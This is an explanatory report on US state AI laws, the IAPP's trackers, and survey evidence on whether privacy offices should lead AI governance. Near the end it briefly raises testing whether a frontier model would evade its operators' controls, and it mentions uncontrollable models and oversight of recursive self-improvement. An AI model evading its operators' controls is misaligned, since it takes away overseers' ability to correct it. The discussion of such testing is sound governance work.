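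The review process will probably take the most work. The law requires the reviewer to be trained for the task and to have authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must also consider the underlying evidence, understand the main factors behind the software's output, and not simply defer to it. An employer that rejects thousands of applicants a year might need several reviewers, depending on how many applicants ask for a review and how much review is commercially reasonable.

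Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, a company will have 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement, if it can be fixed. As of early December 2026, the law's starting date had not changed, and the attorney general had until the law took effect to adopt detailed rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) cautioned in May that x.AI's pending case could delay the new law.

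The IAPP's pages did not keep up with all of these changes. A version of the state tracker's directory last updated on 6 October 2025 gave the original starting date of Colorado's old act, 1 February 2026, rather than 30 June. The March 2026 chart went out of date when Colorado repealed the law with the most entries in it. Anyone who used that edition to plan for 2027 would prepare annual assessments the state no longer requires.

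### What the state chart leaves out

The employer would not find New York City's Local Law 144 in the chart. The law requires employers to regularly audit hiring algorithms for bias, but the chart leaves out laws that apply only to employment. For the same reason, it omits an Illinois law that requires employers to notify current and prospective employees when they use AI, so the chart shows no signed law for Illinois.

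In the notes to the chart, the IAPP names both laws as examples of what it omits and acknowledges that such laws matter to many businesses. Leaving them out keeps the chart to a manageable length when legislators introduce hundreds of bills a year. But hiring is one of the most common uses of AI that legislators regulate, and a busy reader may look only at the rows and miss the notes. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found that states were moving from broad laws toward narrower ones on subjects such as chatbots, health care and pricing, so the omission matters more than it did in 2024.

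The number of entries in a row is also a poor guide to the amount of work. Texas's law has only two, but the state's attorney general can ask a company for records of a system's inputs, outputs, evaluations, monitoring and safeguards, according to the IAPP's review of the 2025 legislative sessions. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can avoid prosecution only if its risk management substantially follows NIST's framework or another recognized one. A Texas deployer therefore has good reason to maintain a full governance program, even though the law does not strictly require one. The chart treats such voluntary measures the same as mandatory ones.

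### Neutrality and the federal dispute

The IAPP describes itself as "policy neutral". According to the notes to its state chart, including or omitting a provision does not express a position on it, and according to an editor's note, its opinion articles are meant to give members a range of views. This is a sensible policy for an association whose members work for regulators, technology companies and the businesses that buy from them. As a result, an employer can learn from the trackers whether a bill requires an audit, but not whether the audit would protect applicants or be worth the cost.

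Neutrality has been useful in the dispute over whether states should regulate AI. A House committee proposed a moratorium on enforcing state AI rules in May 2025, but Congress dropped it. At the end of that year, President Trump issued an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported another attempt to block state laws in June, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

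Whether the federal government could override state AI laws was still unsettled in late November 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC had contested every federal move against those laws since December 2025. The executive order instructs federal lawyers but does not itself repeal any state law. Compliance staff therefore have to keep preparing for state deadlines, including Colorado's, unless a court or Congress intervenes.

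### Frontier models and the pace of development

The F category in the chart covers laws on the most powerful general-purpose models. California's SB 53 requires developers of these models to document their internal governance, share that documentation publicly and with the authorities, and report certain catastrophic risks, including the risk of an incident that could kill more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on the condition that legislators amend it to be nearly identical to SB 53. An employer that only buys hiring software has no duties under either law.

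By December 2026 Illinois had a similar law, and some policymakers had already begun looking beyond this approach. In *A view from DC* (2026), Zweifel-Keegan, who heads the IAPP's Washington office, wrote that the first frontier laws treated a model as a finished object that a developer could evaluate at set points before release. The laws generally determined which models to cover by the computing power used to train them, which is an imprecise measure of what a model can do. Single evaluations before release are also poorly suited to a process in which companies use their latest models to help build the next ones.

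Newer proposals would regulate recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. The RSI Safety Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require developers to report every quarter on how far they had automated their research and how much humans oversaw it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Zweifel-Keegan compared such measures to odometers and speed limits, and noted that recursive self-improvement remained loosely defined.

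The quarterly reports would resemble work compliance staff already do, but someone would first have to decide how to measure automated research. A waiting period is harder to fit into the IAPP's chart, which has no column for limits on how fast a company may develop its next model.

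## Were privacy professionals the right people to govern AI?

The Center's backers made two claims in 2023: that employers were already giving AI oversight to privacy staff, and that privacy staff were well suited to it. The IAPP's surveys mostly support the first claim, although privacy offices usually shared the work and seldom led it. The second claim is harder to test because the surveys measure who does the work and how confident they feel, but not whether AI systems harm fewer people as a result.

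### What the first survey measured

The IAPP gathered much of its early evidence before the release of ChatGPT. For the IAPP's *Privacy and AI Governance Report* (2023), researchers interviewed people at organizations in six industries, including banking, retail and technology. They also held workshops and survey sessions with 120 privacy leaders at an IAPP retreat in July 2022. Koerner, who worked for the IAPP, and Frazier, who worked for the consultancy FTI, wrote the report.

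The main result has been reported in several ways. The IAPP first announced that more than half of organizations were building AI governance on top of mature privacy programs. LaLonde and Kanthasamy, in *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report*, later applied the figure only to respondents designing an approach to AI governance, and added that more than 40% were using existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk. Hughes put it more loosely, telling Tech Brew that AI governance was already landing on "the privacy leader's desk" in over half of cases.

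Hughes's version goes further than the survey result. For example, a bank's risk department might add ten questions about AI to the privacy office's assessment form and run the reviews itself. The bank would be building on its privacy program without giving its privacy leader any new responsibility.

Many of the programs were also at an early stage. According to CPO Magazine's *IAPP Report*, 10% of respondents had no plans for AI governance, and 70% were about to start a program or still setting one up. Only 30% had a central inventory of their models. The survey is fair evidence that organizations found privacy procedures useful when they began governing AI, but it could not show how well those procedures worked.

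### Who leads the work

Two later surveys asked more directly about responsibility. In December 2023, the IAPP (2023) released the AI results of its survey with the accounting and consulting firm EY. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025), produced in partnership with Credo AI, reported on a 2024 survey.

| | Survey with EY | Survey with Credo AI |
|---|---|---|
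| Partner's interest | Sponsor; sells consulting | Co-publisher; sells AI governance software |
| Respondents | More than 500 IAPP members in over 50 countries | More than 670 people in 45 countries and territories |
| Dates | May to July 2023 | Spring 2024 |
| Activity in AI governance | 60% had a dedicated function or would likely set one up within a year | 77% were "currently working on" it |
| Privacy office has a role | 63% | 57% had given it added duties or expected to |
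| Privacy office leads | 16% | 22% |

The 60% and 77% figures come from different questions, so the increase does not measure growth. A company with a draft policy and no staff could truthfully say it was working on AI governance. Only 39% of the organizations in the 2024 survey had an AI governance committee.

In 2023, almost two-thirds of organizations had given the privacy office some responsibility for AI governance, but fewer than one in six had put it in charge, according to an IAPP (2024) summary. In 2024, the privacy office and the legal and compliance department led AI governance equally often (22% each), followed by IT (17%), data governance (10%), ethics and compliance (6%), and security (5%).

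These surveys probably overstate the privacy office's role. The 2023 questionnaire went to IAPP members, who are more likely than other employees to work somewhere with an active privacy office and to know what it does. Casovan acknowledged in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias". The low figures for leadership are therefore more convincing than the high figures for involvement.

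AdExchanger's article also gave a much higher figure, 67%, for companies where the privacy office had primary responsibility. This was probably a misreading, because an IAPP summary of the Credo AI survey gave 67% as the share of respondents who were confident of complying with the EU AI Act when the privacy office was in charge.

Castic and Ruehr, two lawyers who attended the Center's Boston conference in 2023, had reached a similar conclusion without a survey. They thought privacy teams were important because those teams knew how to assess risks and already had procedures that others could adapt. But privacy teams were "not necessarily owning AI governance". At many companies, business managers were leading it or sharing the job, especially where AI was an important part of the product. The lawyers also noticed that companies struggled to find resources when they treated AI governance purely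 as a compliance matter, and that some had more success when they involved the business side.

By 2025 the IAPP itself had moved away from a privacy-centered view. Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde (2025) wrote in their introduction to *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025*, a survey of more than 600 people, that it was "no longer sufficient" to look at the governance of digital technology only through privacy.

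### Confidence is weak evidence of results

The most favorable result for privacy offices comes from the 2024 survey, in which respondents were asked how confident they were that their organization could comply with the EU AI Act. Overall, 52% were somewhat or totally confident, compared with 67% where the privacy office led AI governance, 74% where ethics and compliance led, and 36% where IT led. The IAPP concluded that privacy and ethics offices were likely the better choice to lead.

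That conclusion is too strong. The Act had not yet entered into force when people answered, and its duties for high-risk systems still do not apply, so nobody could check whether the confident organizations complied better than the others. Privacy staff may also know more about European regulation than IT staff do, which would make them more confident without making their company's AI safer. Size may matter too, because larger organizations tend to have more money for governance. Organizations where ethics and compliance led had an average of about 43,000 employees, compared with about 25,000 in the whole sample.

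None of these surveys provides independent evidence that certified staff improve outcomes. A useful study would compare similar organizations with and without AIGP holders and count outcomes such as discriminatory decisions, serious incidents, and risky systems that managers fixed before launch. It would also have to account for the possibility that careful companies are more likely to pay for certification.

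### How privacy offices have done it

The Credo AI report also includes seven company case studies, several of which show how AI governance can start in a privacy office. At Mastercard, the privacy and data strategy teams had worked together to comply with the GDPR, and in 2022 the company brought them into one AI governance program. The core team now screens AI projects, concentrates on the riskier ones, and calls in other experts, such as an intellectual property lawyer, when it needs them. Potentially high-risk projects go to a council chaired by the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer.

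IBM gave its Chief Privacy Office responsibility for AI and later renamed it the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. The office adapted a system it had built to track privacy impact assessments and GDPR compliance. At Randstad, a recruitment company, the legal and data protection department was the first to notice the legal implications of advanced analytics, in 2018. It brought in IT, and the two departments then wrote a set of AI principles.

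These are the companies' own accounts, so they are better evidence of how the programs operate than of how well they work. They also show that privacy offices needed technical help. Mastercard's core team includes data scientists, and IBM's includes people with software development backgrounds. Boston Consulting Group instead had a chief AI ethics officer and a council of senior executives oversee its process.

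Azelya Tanriverdi, director of data privacy at Fitch Ratings, argues from experience that a lack of technical training need not disqualify privacy staff. In the IAPP's *Why privacy teams are the missing link in AI governance*, Tanriverdi admits to never having used the programming language Python and to feeling horror when first assigned AI reviews. But Tanriverdi found that most of the work was about purpose, accountability, and what happens to people when things go wrong. Privacy staff already review software they could not have written, by asking questions and making sure somebody answers them. Tanriverdi accepts that somebody else may have to check the fairness measurements or notice that a model's performance is drifting.

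This is a good argument for having privacy staff coordinate AI governance, as long as the company has the other experts. Teresa Troester-Falk, a privacy consultant, worries about companies that don't. In *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, she divides the work into what privacy staff should keep, what they should learn, what they should redirect to others, and what the company should buy.

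Deletion requests show why privacy staff have to learn something about how AI models work. They already know how to find a customer's records and have a vendor erase them. But if the vendor has used those records to train a model, erasing the originals does not remove their influence on it. The vendor may have to retrain the model or use a specialized technique to make it "unlearn" them. A privacy officer needs to know enough to ask what deletion means for that system and how the vendor can demonstrate it, but does not have to design the remedy.

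Privacy staff may help write the rule that a high-risk system needs a bias test before launch, but Troester-Falk would have data scientists choose the measurements and run the test. Security teams should likewise test whether an attacker can manipulate a model. In practice, those teams may be overloaded or may not exist, so the privacy office ends up doing their work. Troester-Falk cites an IAPP finding that 68% of privacy professionals have taken on AI governance duties. Some may have been the best choice for the work, while others may have taken it on because nobody else volunteered.

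### The 2026 skills framework

In September 2026 the Center published its own answer to the question of who does this work. Casovan and colleagues drew on the IAPP's surveys from 2023 to 2026 and on research by the UK government and several nonprofits. From January to July 2026 they also collected public job profiles, from several regions and industries, that explicitly called for AI governance work. They sorted the work into eight types:

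- policy, governance, legal and risk;
- technical, product, ethics and assurance.

Assurance means checking, often independently, that a system and its controls work as claimed. The researchers then fitted the jobs to a standard template from the EU cybersecurity agency's framework for classifying cybersecurity work. The Center's advisory board and outside specialists commented on drafts. One part of the researchers' framework covers executives accountable for AI governance, and the other covers the professionals who carry it out.

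Privacy is not one of the eight types. A privacy officer could arguably fill several of them, most obviously policy, legal and risk, but would need different training for technical or product work. Casovan concluded that AI governance "is not just one thing" and that organizations spread it across many roles. This fits Hughes's cautious view at the launch much better than Montgomery's confident one.

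Job profiles show what employers want, which may differ from what employees do, and the account of the method does not give the number of profiles. The researchers chose only profiles that mentioned AI governance explicitly, so they may have missed engineers who test models every day under another job title. The framework is still a better guide for an employer than the general claim about privacy staff, because a manager can go through the eight types and see which ones nobody in the organization covers.

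### Fewer people for more work

The case for building on privacy programs also assumes that privacy staff have time for AI. ISACA's annual survey of more than 1,800 privacy professionals in its own community casts doubt on this (ISACA, 2026). The median privacy team had five people, down from eight a year earlier. Half of the respondents expected their budget to fall in the next 12 months, and only 22% expected it to rise. Technical expertise was the most common skills gap, and 47% thought their technical privacy roles were understaffed.

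The fall from eight to five may overstate the change, since ISACA did not necessarily reach the same organizations in both years. By contrast, in a Cisco survey of 5,200 IT, technology and security professionals with privacy duties, 90% reported that their companies had expanded their privacy programs because of AI, according to Security MEA's *AI Is Reshaping Data Privacy and Governance Priorities*. Both results could be true, because a company can give its privacy program more work while employing fewer people to do it.

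That combination would be bad for AI governance. A privacy team of five that has to review every new AI tool on top of its usual work has little time to question what product teams tell it. In the IAPP's *Navigate* (2026), 20% of nearly 600 respondents put a lack of money for governance staff, practices and tools among their top three from a list of 22 risks.

Privacy teams, however, have experience absorbing newcomers. In ISACA's survey, 55% of respondents said that at least half of their privacy staff had started in a different field. If people could move into privacy, a company can presumably also retrain privacy staff for AI governance or bring engineers into a governance team, though retraining takes time and money.

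### Research by an association that sells training

The IAPP has measured a shortage of AI governance skills while selling a course, an exam and a textbook that address it. In the 2023 survey, 33% of respondents named a lack of professional training and certification as a challenge, and the IAPP printed this figure directly above a link to the AIGP. Its partners also had commercial interests, since FTI and EY sell advice and Credo AI, one of the Center's foundational supporters, sells governance software. ISACA has a similar conflict of interest. Its article on shrinking privacy teams promotes its own technical privacy credential, and Maundrill reported that ISACA also planned an AI governance credential.

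The IAPP's conflict of interest does not make its results false, and it has published several that do little to help its sales. One is that the privacy office led in 16% of organizations. Another is that only 13% of respondents to the 2024 survey chose an absence of professional training or certification as a challenge in delivering AI governance, while 49% chose a lack of understanding of AI and its underlying technologies. The drop from 33% to 13% may reflect the arrival of the AIGP and other courses, or differences between the two surveys.

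Respondents' statements about needing staff call for particular caution, because hiring and budgets are a better measure of demand. In 2024, 98% of respondents expected to need more people for AI governance over the following year, but the IAPP found that only 8% of organizations were recruiting AI governance professionals. Some respondents may have planned to retrain existing employees, which would be good for the IAPP's business. Others may have agreed that they needed more staff without having the money to hire them.

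### Does compliance work change the product?

The model the Center inherited from privacy faces a deeper objection. Ari Waldman, a legal scholar, argues that companies can turn privacy law into paperwork that protects them while their products keep collecting as much data as before. *Industry Unbound* (2021), based on Waldman's research inside technology companies, describes privacy staff who are often sincere but work within limits set by their employers. The policies, assessments and training they produce can persuade regulators, and the staff themselves, that the company takes privacy seriously.

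Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had taken a more favorable view in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), after interviewing privacy officers in five countries. They found that leading officers in the United States and Germany influenced business decisions and had placed people with privacy duties inside business units. These officers did more than follow detailed rules, partly because broad legal standards, active regulators and public pressure gave executives a reason to listen to them.

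The two accounts differ partly because the researchers talked to different people. For an earlier article, *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman interviewed engineers and others who worked on products, and found that chief privacy officers' ambitious ideas often did not reach them. The IAPP's surveys can also miss this gap, because the respondents are mostly governance staff answering questions about governance. One result from the FTI research supports Waldman. CPO Magazine reported that about 80% of respondents said their high-level statements on responsible AI had not yet become easy-to-understand requirements for developers.

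AI governance depends a great deal on whether its staff have the power to stop a launch. A company can file an impact assessment for a hiring tool without ever comparing how the tool ranks men and women, or it can require that comparison before release and give someone the authority to block the release. The EU AI Act does not require companies to appoint anyone with the protections that the GDPR gives a data protection officer. If Bamberger and Mulligan are right about what made privacy officers effective, AI governance staff will need similar backing from regulators or executives, which a certificate cannot provide.

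### Frontier models and present harms

Compliance skills are least likely to be enough at the companies that build the most powerful models. Such a company may need to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it would evade its operators' controls. Somebody has to design tests for this and recognize when a reassuring result is misleading. An experienced privacy officer can make sure the tests happen before release, record the results and report incidents, as the new frontier-model laws require. But they generally cannot judge whether the tests were any good.

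Most organizations do not build such models, so this objection matters less to them. A hospital or bank that buys AI is more likely to need someone to examine the contract, watch for errors and deal with complaints. The IAPP designed much of the AIGP around this work, but people may mistake the credential for evidence that its holder can oversee a frontier laboratory.

People also disagree about which risks deserve more attention. In a column of 2 December 2026, Casovan wrote that catastrophic risk was still the main topic in the United States, particularly on the coasts, while other regions tended to focus more on harms from systems already in use. Casovan had just spoken on a panel in Brussels with Lara Groves of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, and Anahita Valakche of Microsoft. The panel discussed a concern that fear of catastrophe can overshadow current problems with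 AI, and recognized that both kinds of risk need research and mitigation.

The concern is reasonable because executives and legislators have limited time, but the column gives no evidence that attention to catastrophe has slowed work on present harms. Neither kind of risk makes the other less serious. An applicant rejected by a biased tool has already suffered a loss, and an uncontrollable model could do far more damage and leave no chance to correct the mistake.

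Casovan looked for common ground and found that both camps want people to direct how AI develops, stay involved throughout a system's life, and carry out independent audits and evaluations. The agreement on audits is the most useful because a company can act on it, but in practice the two camps' audits have little in common. An auditor of a hiring tool needs data on how it treats different groups of applicants and the skill to interpret that data, while an auditor of a frontier laboratory needs access to unreleased models and internal records, and enough expertise to disagree with the people who built the models.

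Some policymakers and companies now favor placing auditors inside frontier laboratories. Casovan told AdExchanger that companies elsewhere are asking accountants and internal auditors to review AI systems. This raises the question of how to train them.
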